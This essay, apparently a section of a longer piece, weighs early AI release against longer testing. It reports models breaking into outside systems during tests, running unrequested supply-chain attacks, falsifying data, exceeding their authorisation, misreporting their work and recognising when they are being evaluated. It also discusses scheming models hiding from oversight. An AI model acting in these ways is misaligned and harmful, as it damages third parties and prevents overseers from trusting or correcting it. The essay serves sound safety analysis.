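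Financial incentives can delay a correction even when everyone acts honestly, because an organisation that earns money from a system will want stronger evidence before withdrawing it. Suppose a chatbot earns its developer €1 million a week and is worth another €2 million a week to its users. It may have a fault that does €10 million of harm a week, of which the developer would bear €2 million. Suspending the chatbot during an investigation benefits society overall once the chance that the fault is real passes 30%, because the expected harm then exceeds the €3 million a week lost by suspending it. The developer weighs its €1 million against €2 million of harm, so it waits until the chance reaches 50%. If the fault is real, people go on being harmed while the evidence builds up, even though the detection lag may already be over.

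User attachment raises the developer's threshold further. If angry customers would leave and cost it another €500,000 a week, it would wait until it was 75% sure. In April 2025, the faulty version of GPT-4o was a few days old, so few people could have become attached to it. By August, many users had relied on GPT-4o for more than a year, and removing it brought an immediate backlash.

Governments have similar incentives. Australian ministers had promised large savings from Robodebt, and admitting that the method was unlawful meant giving up those savings and returning what people had already paid. The Royal Commission later put the scheme's savings at about A$406 million and the cost of running it and winding it up at A$971 million. In Michigan, the penalties went into a fund that helped pay for the agency's administration.

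Fear of liability gives organisations another reason to deny an error. California law normally bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't discourage repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover strict product liability, where a plaintiff need only show that the product was defective. A chatbot developer facing such claims in California therefore has some reason to worry that a safety fix will help the plaintiff. There is no evidence that this worry has delayed a fix to ChatGPT.

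OpenAI's long-running model had no paying customers, which probably made it easier to pause. The pause still slowed the company's own research, and Transformer points out that no law required it, so the decision counts in OpenAI's favour. But it is weaker evidence of what a company would do with a popular product just before a competitor's launch.

The second premise of the case for early release was that someone can and will correct the error. In two of these cases, insiders had raised concerns before release. OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off, and Australian government lawyers doubted that averaging was legal. Those in charge went ahead both times. OpenAI reversed its decision within a week of launch because users' reactions made the fault plain and an earlier version was ready. It took a court case to make the Australian government reverse its decision.

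### How typical are these cases?

Five well-known cases are enough to show what is possible, but not how often errors occur or how long they typically take to correct. These cases are well known because someone found the error and it became news, so they exclude faults that a developer quietly fixed in an hour and faults that nobody has noticed yet.

The unnoticed errors matter more for the argument, because leaving them out makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose a developer's systems have ten faults. Users find five within a week, and the other five are still undiscovered after two years. The developer's records would show an average detection time of less than a week, although the true average is more than a year.

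Databases of AI incidents have the same problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, draws mainly on news stories. It records when an incident happened and when reports of it appeared, but usually not when someone who could act recognised the fault or when the harm ended. Researchers have mostly used such databases to classify harms and failures, and rarely to measure how long errors took to find and correct.

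The figures for medical devices are better, because American manufacturers must report many recalls to the regulator, which also knows how many devices it has authorised. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the rest came later. This suggests that a few months without reported problems after release are weak evidence that a system has no serious fault. However, these intervals don't show when patients first suffered harm, and a recall may only mean a software correction.

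The public has no comparable figures for general-purpose models. California requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but according to Transformer these summaries are confidential and have no minimum content requirements. Outsiders learned of the failures in OpenAI's long-running model only because the company chose to describe them, more than two months after the unauthorised post.

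## What would a finished evaluation have caught?

The fifth premise of the case for early release is that the remaining tests would not have prevented enough harm to justify the wait. In the extension of Gans's model, a developer facing a 25% chance of harm did better to wait only if t, the tests' chance of revealing that harm, exceeded about 0.72. That figure assumes the developer always acts on a bad result. If the tests reveal the harm 90% of the time and the developer then holds the system back 80% of the time, the effective value of t is 0.72, and waiting is about as good as releasing early.

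### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of its uses, and testers run n independent trials that resemble those uses. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a result with no failures would have been less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

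A clean result in 3,000 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000. On a service with 10 million uses a day, that could mean 10,000 failures a day. A fault that occurs once in a million uses would appear about ten times a day, but 3,000 trials would have only a 0.3% chance of showing it. Testers would need three million clean trials to bring the upper limit down to one in a million.

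They can afford that many if the answers are short and a program can score them. Long tasks can be too expensive to repeat that often. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and three million about $500 million.

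An evaluation with too few trials can miss a rare fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes a simulated research task that Apollo Research used to test whether models would falsify data labels. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing any falsification.

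In another version of the task, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. The upper bound on its falsification rate in that version is 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700. That is a good result, but it applies only to that task with that explanation.

Both assumptions behind the bound often fail. Trials aren't independent if they are small variations on the same few questions, so 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions may provide little more evidence than 30 trials. Tests also may not resemble actual use. Suppose the benefits office's chatbot calculates appeal deadlines correctly unless a claimant writes the month before the day. If the office's testers all write the day first, they could run a million trials without finding that fault, though a tester who thought to try the other order would find it in minutes.

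Testers choose difficult cases on purpose because these can reveal a suspected weakness in far fewer trials than random sampling would need. OpenAI, for example, builds some of its tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly. It warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary use, so these tests can't show how often users will encounter the weakness.

To estimate that, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given earlier models. Astra took over at the last step of each task, and another model simulated the software tools' responses. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious, meaning that they involved an action, such as deleting stored data without asking, that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Sol had 73 such flags. Astra's rate was about 1 in 1,600, so a random sample of 3,000 tasks would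 probably have contained only one or two. The replay is closer to real use than an invented test, but OpenAI's engineers are not typical customers, and the company treats the result mainly as a guide to the risks of internal use.

### What testers can do in a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, relaying the same report, adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The same month METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Rushed ability tests tend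 to underestimate a model because testers run out of time before they find the best way to use it.

Testing periods were still short in 2026. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could run the model at high volume and read its reasoning on only two of them. It still completed at least 30,000 runs, but it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intend. Its reasons were that the testing period was short and that the model frequently remarked that it was probably in a test. More runs of the same kind would not have resolved the second problem. Testers need time to read what the model did, form an explanation and design a new test to check it.

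A test can also be too easy. AISI had expected to use its simulated company network for several months, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into it in every completed run. The result therefore gives only a lower bound on the models' ability. It is also weak evidence of how they would perform against real companies, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned.

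AISI published that result on 1 December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers got the model with stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Late publication may not affect the developer's decision, but it can matter to everyone else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the finding to urge organisations to reassess their defences. By then GPT-6 Astra, which had passed the same test, had been in use for almost three months.

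### When a model can tell it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo measured it by counting the runs in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Astra did so in 41.1% of runs at high reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest setting. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of runs at high effort.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them. Only the other half are then evidence of how it behaves in use, so 3,000 clean trials count as 1,500, and the upper bound on its failure rate doubles to 1 in 500. If it recognises every test, the trials set no upper bound. Apollo's figures count only the cases where Astra wrote that it recognised a test. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better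 than Sol does, so the true share of tests it recognises could be higher.

Realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. In OpenAI's replay of its staff's tasks, Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI repeated its comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on those tasks, but weaker evidence about how often Astra misbehaves when it believes the work is real.

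Models' awareness of being tested seems to be increasing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. thezvi infers that future versions will always know when they are in a test unless OpenAI changes course. Evidence from a few models can't establish that, but a developer can't assume that next year's tests will be as informative as this year's.

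In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results from before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in use or what risks it will pose. One cause is evaluation awareness, and another is that people use systems in situations nobody tested. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, adds that testing AI agents one at a time can't always predict how they behave together, because the size of the group can change the outcome. Before releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI noticed in internal testing that several agents working for the same user were communicating with each other, but none of the measurements in Astra's system card covered that behaviour.

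### A release that OpenAI stopped

Despite these limits, tests before release sometimes change a decision. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, the model exceeded its authorisation and was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done.

CBS News reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up at obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models. An ordinary trial with users might therefore have missed the problem or even counted it in the model's favour, because users who get finished work may not ask how the model obtained it. A false account of the work would make the problem even harder to notice.

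The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That was 50 days after the announcement, and customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

OpenAI has given no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the decision prevented. The extra time also didn't fully solve the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned the day after the announcement that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a fault may not remove the cause. He welcomed OpenAI's decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices.

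### A fault that OpenAI knew about

GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. OpenAI gave it to a limited set of customers on 3 September 2026 and planned a wider release within days, as Bensinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. On 28 September, AISI reported that the model sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks during tests where nobody had asked it to. These attacks insert harmful code into software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

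All of this happened in a simulation, in which other language models imitated the internet and the people on it. AISI gave Astra security problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and made it look as though someone had left internet access on by accident. AISI also switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. The 29.2% is therefore the rate under conditions chosen to provoke the behaviour, not an estimate of how often it happens to customers.

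OpenAI knew the main finding before release, although the publication dates suggest otherwise. Its system card of 3 September reported that Astra had attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.25%. The card's change log lists several later revisions but not the addition of these results, and Gooding had described them in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by 8 September, the day before the first revision. It is less clear whether OpenAI had the 29.2% figure by the release date.

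The evaluation was incomplete because AISI had not finished its follow-up experiments. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. AISI could not yet say whether Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that no real people are involved, which would make the result much less worrying. But it noted that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated offers limited reassurance.

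AISI's test also gave a different ranking of the two models from the other tests of misbehaviour.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious flags in replayed staff tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsifies data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completes an unrequested supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

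The first and last rows concern nearly the same question of whether a model stuck on a hard security problem will attack something it was not told to attack. OpenAI's test gave the model two planted targets inside the testing system, while AISI's gave it what looked like the open internet. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the first kind of result as evidence that customers can trust the model's judgement. A developer that finished all its own tests but skipped the outside one would have seen only improvement.

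OpenAI had reasons to release Astra. It was replacing a model that did worse on most of these tests, and it was released with the filters on and a monitor that watches for unauthorised actions. But the monitor works alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor stops it, as Gooding points out. A successful supply-chain attack is also hard to reverse, because other people may install the altered software before anyone notices. A test result about that kind of harm deserves more weight than a reader might give a single row in the table.

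Waiting for AISI's last experiments would have prevented harm only if the results could have changed OpenAI's decision to release Astra. The company had already decided that a 12% rate in one version of the test was acceptable given its safeguards. It might have reconsidered if it had learned that Astra attacks even when it believes its targets are real. But if no plausible result would have stopped the release, finishing the tests first would only have delayed it.

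### When testing does the harm

So far, the only drawback of waiting has been delay. In 2026, however, several models harmed or endangered outsiders while companies and governments were still training or testing them.

| When | Who was running the models | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| June, in at least one case | OpenAI | Accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation |
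| July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data |
| Disclosed in July | Anthropic | Gained access to the systems of three outside organisations |
| 25–28 July | AISI | Made 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations |
| September | OpenAI | Got answers from an outside chatbot despite having no permission to use the internet |

The Hugging Face breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Transformer reported that both were being tested on their cyber abilities and that Hugging Face stored the answers to the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

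AISI's own incident happened while AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The attempts failed, and the only known harm was the work of removing what the models left behind. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was not surprised by the outcome, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters.

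Correction was slow in the Australian case. At least one of the intrusions happened in June, but the government didn't hear of it until September, through an email to a public mailbox. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI apologised and promised to help the affected agencies. An outside organisation can't start repairing damage it doesn't know about, even if the developer ended the test long ago.

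These incidents weaken the assumption that a system can't harm anyone until it is released. Ability tests are particularly risky because they usually run without safeguards. Longer testing therefore gives a system more time in which it may get out of the test environment.

That is a reason to test more carefully rather than to release sooner. Early release doesn't remove the risk, because the developer usually keeps testing the model and its staff keep using it. Isolating the model does reduce the risk. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after the September incident and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. AISI published an account of its own new security measures on 1 October.

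Isolation makes tests less realistic, though. AISI designed its test of Astra after models had attacked real software projects, and this time Astra could not reach any real system. But because the environment was simulated, Astra could spot mistakes in it, which makes the result hard to interpret. Testers who want a model to behave as it would in use have to make the test convincing, and a test is most convincing when it is connected to the real world.

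### What more testing finds, and what only use reveals

Further testing is most likely to find faults that are fairly common, that someone has thought to measure, and that appear even if the model detects that it is being tested. These include wrong legal deadlines and most of a model's dangerous abilities, which testers can look for directly. Expert attackers also find things that ordinary users won't report. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that an attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. The centre had early access to the product but did this part of its testing after the release. Relying on users to reveal the flaws would have been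 a poor alternative, because a criminal who found them would have had good reason to keep quiet.

Some faults require a different test rather than more time on the existing ones. Another month of OpenAI's usual checks would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which none of them measured, or the failures of the long-running model, which appeared only in tasks longer than the tests. Once staff knew what to look for, they could build tests for both. Developers learn what to test for in cases like these by seeing the model used, and a small group of users may be enough.

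Very rare faults are different because finding them does depend on the number of trials. A service used 10 million times a day handles more requests within minutes than most test sets contain. Replaying old tasks narrows the gap, but those tasks include only what people asked earlier models to do, and new abilities attract new requests. Determined attackers also outnumber testers. The Centre for Future Generations notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had tested the safeguards thoroughly before then.

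The effects that are hardest to test for in advance build up over time, such as a chatbot's influence on pupils' motivation, or arise when thousands of companies' agents interact. Delaying a release to finish the planned tests gives almost no protection against such harms unless those tests include a long trial with real users.

The value of t therefore depends on both the unfinished test and the fault. For the benefits office's chatbot, t was close to 1, because the missing test covered appeals and the fault was a wrong appeal deadline. If the office had finished the appeals test and still had 1,000 general conversations to run, t would have been close to 1 for an error that affected one conversation in 100, but only about 0.01 for one that affected one in 100,000.

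## Can developers still learn from use when failures are hidden or catastrophic?

OpenAI's argument for learning from use began with its experience with GPT-3, an early language model. In June 2020 the company started letting outside developers build applications on it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the misuse it saw differed from what its research had led it to expect. The company had mostly prepared for influence operations, in which someone uses a model to produce political disinformation, but it caught hundreds of users trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

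OpenAI also capped the length of GPT-3's answers, because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A trial with longer answers then showed that the cap made little difference to how often users broke the rules. The company came to think short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger. More tests before release would probably not have corrected this misjudgment, because the testers would have worked from the same expectations.

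This experience supports limited release better than general release. GPT-3 began as a private trial. OpenAI tried new uses with a few customers first and dropped the waiting list only when it was more confident of catching misuse. It also says some models benefit more than others from study before release, and it doesn't recommend its approach for every AI system. OpenAI also asks which kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect. Nobody can identify these from two years of records that contain only the misuse somebody noticed.

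### Progress in small steps

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a single leap. By 2025 it expected a series of systems instead, each more useful than the last. If that is right, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, and everyone else has time to adapt to each before the next arrives. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

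The case for learning through deployment assumes that successive systems are similar enough for lessons from one to apply to the next. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and it includes the "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible outcomes. It also expects that some future models may be too risky to release despite their benefits. It might then test those models in secure settings and release only the tools or technologies they develop. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment therefore doesn't extend to every system it might build.

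Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, thinks learning from use works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubts that OpenAI does this, since its new systems can differ a lot from the old ones (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

### What GPT-2 showed

OpenAI and a former employee disagree about an early test of this policy. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It gave some journalists a limited demonstration, then released a partial version and, months later, the whole model. The feared misuse didn't follow. OpenAI now describes the episode as "outsized caution" that came from expecting AGI to arrive in one leap.

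Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about GPT-2's release and later led OpenAI's policy research, says none of the reasoning behind that release depended on a sudden leap. OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each, which he considers an early form of iterative deployment. Nolan reports that he worries the new account sets a burden of proof under which a developer keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

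Brundage seems right that this was a staged release. It could have been slower than necessary, but the harmless outcome doesn't show that it was. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 5%, it would have expected none 19 times out of 20. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it. Releasing it in steps let the company find out while it could still stop the release.

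### How much a quiet release shows

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability µ that its system is dangerous. Let s be the probability that a dangerous system, at full use, gives a warning during a certain period. If the period passes without one, the developer should lower its estimate from µ to

µ(1 − s)/(1 − µs).

This is Gans's formula with s in place of the share of adopters. In Gans's version, full adoption is certain to reveal the harm. The table drops that assumption and starts from µ = 20%.

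| Chance of a warning (s) | After one quiet release | After ten, if each gives a fresh chance | After ten, if a fault that stays hidden once always does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.02% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A release without visible failures is reassuring only to the extent that the fault would have shown itself. The last two columns also show why a long record of safe releases persuades some people and not others. If each release is an independent chance to see the fault, ten releases without a visible failure are strong evidence that it is absent, even when s is only 0.5, but if the fault stays hidden for the same reason every time, the later releases add no evidence beyond the first.

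The formula also assumes that safe systems never raise an alarm. Suppose harmless but clumsy systems trigger one 30% of the time, while dangerous systems, which are better at avoiding notice, trigger one only 10% of the time. If a release triggers no alarm, the developer's estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous should then rise from 20% to about 24%.

### Behaving well while someone is watching

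A system can hide a fault from a test without being intelligent. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) retells an experiment by Charles Ofria, a researcher who worked with small self-copying programs. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. This worked at first, but then the copying rate in the main population began to rise. The programs had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and stop copying there.

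Korzekwa uses this case to show that tests can mislead, but it also supports learning from use. Ofria discovered the problem because the programs behaved differently in the main population, where copying faster gave them an advantage. A system that can plan might be harder to catch this way. If it has aims that its developer would object to, it has a reason to behave well in ordinary use as well as in tests, for as long as people can shut it down.

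In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to trying out a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before giving him a country. Bob may behave well in the town only because its people can still throw him out. For a fault like Bob's, s depends on what the system stands to gain, so a small trial, or even millions of ordinary conversations, may not reveal the fault.

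Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks such complete concealment is unlikely, and he debates the point with critics in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He argues that current models make mistakes in everything else they do, so it would be odd if they hid their aims perfectly. Researchers have already caught models scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of their own. Complete concealment would also require a model to pass up smaller gains so that some later model could take over.

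Barak adds that companies run many copies of their models, so some would probably give themselves away. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance of catching at least one would be over 99%. But copies of the same model share weights and may all behave the same way, in which case 1,000 copies might provide little more information than one.

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies ways to control untrustworthy AI systems, expects researchers to be able to study some scheming models, but in the same discussion he described how this could fail. In his scenario, every schemer above some level of ability hides reliably, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then catch only the weaker schemers, which might differ from the stronger ones in important ways. Near the level where hiding becomes reliable, they couldn't tell whether a new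 training method had stopped a model from scheming or made it slightly better at hiding. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest problems to study, but still expected useful results, even if researchers learned only that scheming was getting worse.

The break-ins during testing in 2026 partly support Barak's view. They were more serious than a chatbot's wrong answers, developers learned about them, and OpenAI changed how it trains its models. But those models seem to have been pursuing immediate goals, such as getting the answers to a test. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often a model that was waiting for a better opportunity would reveal that it was doing so.

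### Removing the symptom

Developers can also make their own warnings less informative. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also learn to write software that fails without a message, so the executive sees fewer problems even though customers have as many as before.

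Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, has the same effect. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This removes faults raters notice and favours faults they overlook. Korzekwa gives an example from OpenAI, which used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object.

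The flattering version of GPT-4o fits Wentworth's prediction, since training on users' ratings had encouraged the flattery. The public still noticed the fault within days. Ratings of single answers had hidden the problem, but it became obvious when people compared whole conversations, and their feedback led to its correction.

Once a developer has trained a model on a failure, the original test is much less informative. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the training removed the cause and a 40% chance that it only taught the model to pass the test. The model would pass in either case, so passing doesn't change these odds. The model's behavior in situations that weren't part of the training can distinguish the two explanations, and limited use provides many such situations.

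Two results for GPT-6 Astra seem to fit this pattern. The model did much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own test of attacks on planted targets, but worse in AISI's test of unrequested supply-chain attacks. Training may have removed the behaviour only in situations similar to OpenAI's test, although other differences between the tests could also explain the results.

A researcher who had written a paper on scheming with Barak expected such results to become harder to interpret. As models get better at recognising tests and developers train against the misbehaviour they see, the measured rate of misbehaviour will fall towards zero whether or not the training has really worked. The researcher added that users and companies put up with bad behaviour from a model that is useful enough, and gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. When people tolerate misbehaviour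 in this way, seeing it doesn't lead to a correction.

### Faults nobody thinks to look for

Some faults stay hidden even when nobody conceals them. Wentworth imagines asking a model for a cheap fusion generator that people can build at home. The design works as promised and spreads around the world. But nobody asked the model whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, so its answer didn't cover that risk. Years of successful use wouldn't reveal this fault until someone built the bomb, and by then the plans would be too widespread to withdraw.

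Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly harmed people's brains. Laboratory tests could not show the damage, which became clear only after decades of widespread use. He somewhat overstates how hidden the danger was, because doctors knew that lead was poisonous and some warned against the fuel in the 1920s. But he is right that trial and error works badly when the results take decades to appear.

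The example counts against short tests as much as against early release, because another month in the laboratory would not have revealed the slow damage either. Someone deciding in the 1920s would have had to rely on what doctors already knew about lead or wait a very long time for better evidence.

### When the first failure is too large

Even a perfectly clear warning can come too late to use. In reply to Barak, Yudkowsky distinguished the period when developers can observe their failures and learn from them from the period when "failure kills the observer". In the second period, s could be 1 without helping anyone, because the catastrophe itself would be the warning. In Gans's example, raising the damage from 5 to 500 lowers the limit for early release from 32% to about 0.4%, even though full use is certain to reveal the harm.

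Barak expects many intermediate failures before that point. Models that leak private data come first, then models that can match an expert hacker, then a team of hackers, then a powerful state, and finally models that could kill everyone. If alignment is getting worse, he thinks the damage will grow visibly. He accepts that people could explain these failures away and still end in disaster, but he argues that they would have wasted many chances to avoid it.

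Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, agreed in the discussion that progress will be fairly continuous but thinks it will also be fast. He did not expect one AI system to take over its own company's data centre and be caught before another tried something similar and succeeded. Speed matters because developers need time to learn from failures, and OpenAI probably needed at least a month to correct its long-running model. If a developer needs two months to learn from a failure and builds a much more dangerous system every month, its lessons will always come from earlier, less dangerous systems, even if each step along the way is small.

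Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would make good use of warnings. Their *Will there be warning shots?* argues that any clear disaster people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system than the kind the two fear. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* adds that a warning doesn't help people who don't know what to do about it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines possible events such as AI-caused pandemics and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and finds it "quite plausible" that none would produce an adequate response.

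OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence against this pessimism. The company paused training after one of its agents got around a restriction, and it cancelled a release when tests showed that the model exceeded its authorisation. Those responses cost money and delayed its work, but they did not show that it understood the cause well enough to prevent the same fault in a stronger model.

### Do lessons carry over to stronger systems?

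Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection would still apply even if every developer responded well. Developers have to make a system safe before it can overpower them, using methods that will still work once it can, and they can't fully test those methods in advance. They could trick a weaker system into believing it had a chance to take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system developers can fool differs from one that finds a real opportunity and understands it.

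Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with Newton's physics, which made accurate predictions in many fields but fails at speeds near that of light. Before Einstein, the only signs of trouble were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have needed great courage to forbid an interstellar delivery because of that discrepancy. The example shows that a method can succeed many times and then fail under new conditions, but it doesn't show how often this happens. One participant in the discussion with Barak said that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from incentives that the power to take over would change a system's behaviour in a way that matters, but they offer no direct observation of such a system.

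Barak sees the problem as a long series of small steps, in which developers only have to apply lessons from each model to the next, which will do somewhat longer tasks with somewhat less supervision. thezvi replies that some steps have been large, citing GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which all seemed to him to open up new possibilities. He also expects safeguards to fail together, because a skill that defeats one will often defeat the others. If four safeguards each miss a tenth of attempts, one attempt in 10,000 gets past all of them when they fail independently, but one in ten does when the same skill defeats all four.

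In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) considers whether very careful trial and error could work even inside a guarded laboratory. He imagines a team that takes every available precaution while trying to make a powerful AI reliably accept correction. The team also tests copies of the AI that believe nobody is watching. Harms gives rough chances of disaster from a sudden jump in ability (25%), deception (50%) and confusion about what the team wants (70%). If these risks are independent, the team has about an 11% chance of success. He concludes that the approach would probably fail but isn't certain to.

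Wentworth, who is sure that it would fail, answered that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related. He thinks a result is as likely to move them in the wrong direction as in the right one. The false-alarm calculation shows that a result can mislead people, but he gives little evidence that this happens half the time.

He thinks fields make progress through trial and error when enough customers can recognise a bad product. Claimants who miss an appeal deadline soon find out that the chatbot was wrong, but customers have no similar way to tell whether a model would still accept being shut down if it could refuse.

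### What waiting can add

Theory alone has a poor record too. OpenAI's research led it to prepare for the wrong kinds of misuse, which it discovered only after people used its models. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that their basic argument dates mostly from 2005 to 2008, long before today's language models. Its age doesn't make it wrong, but people who trust it should be able to say what evidence would change their minds.

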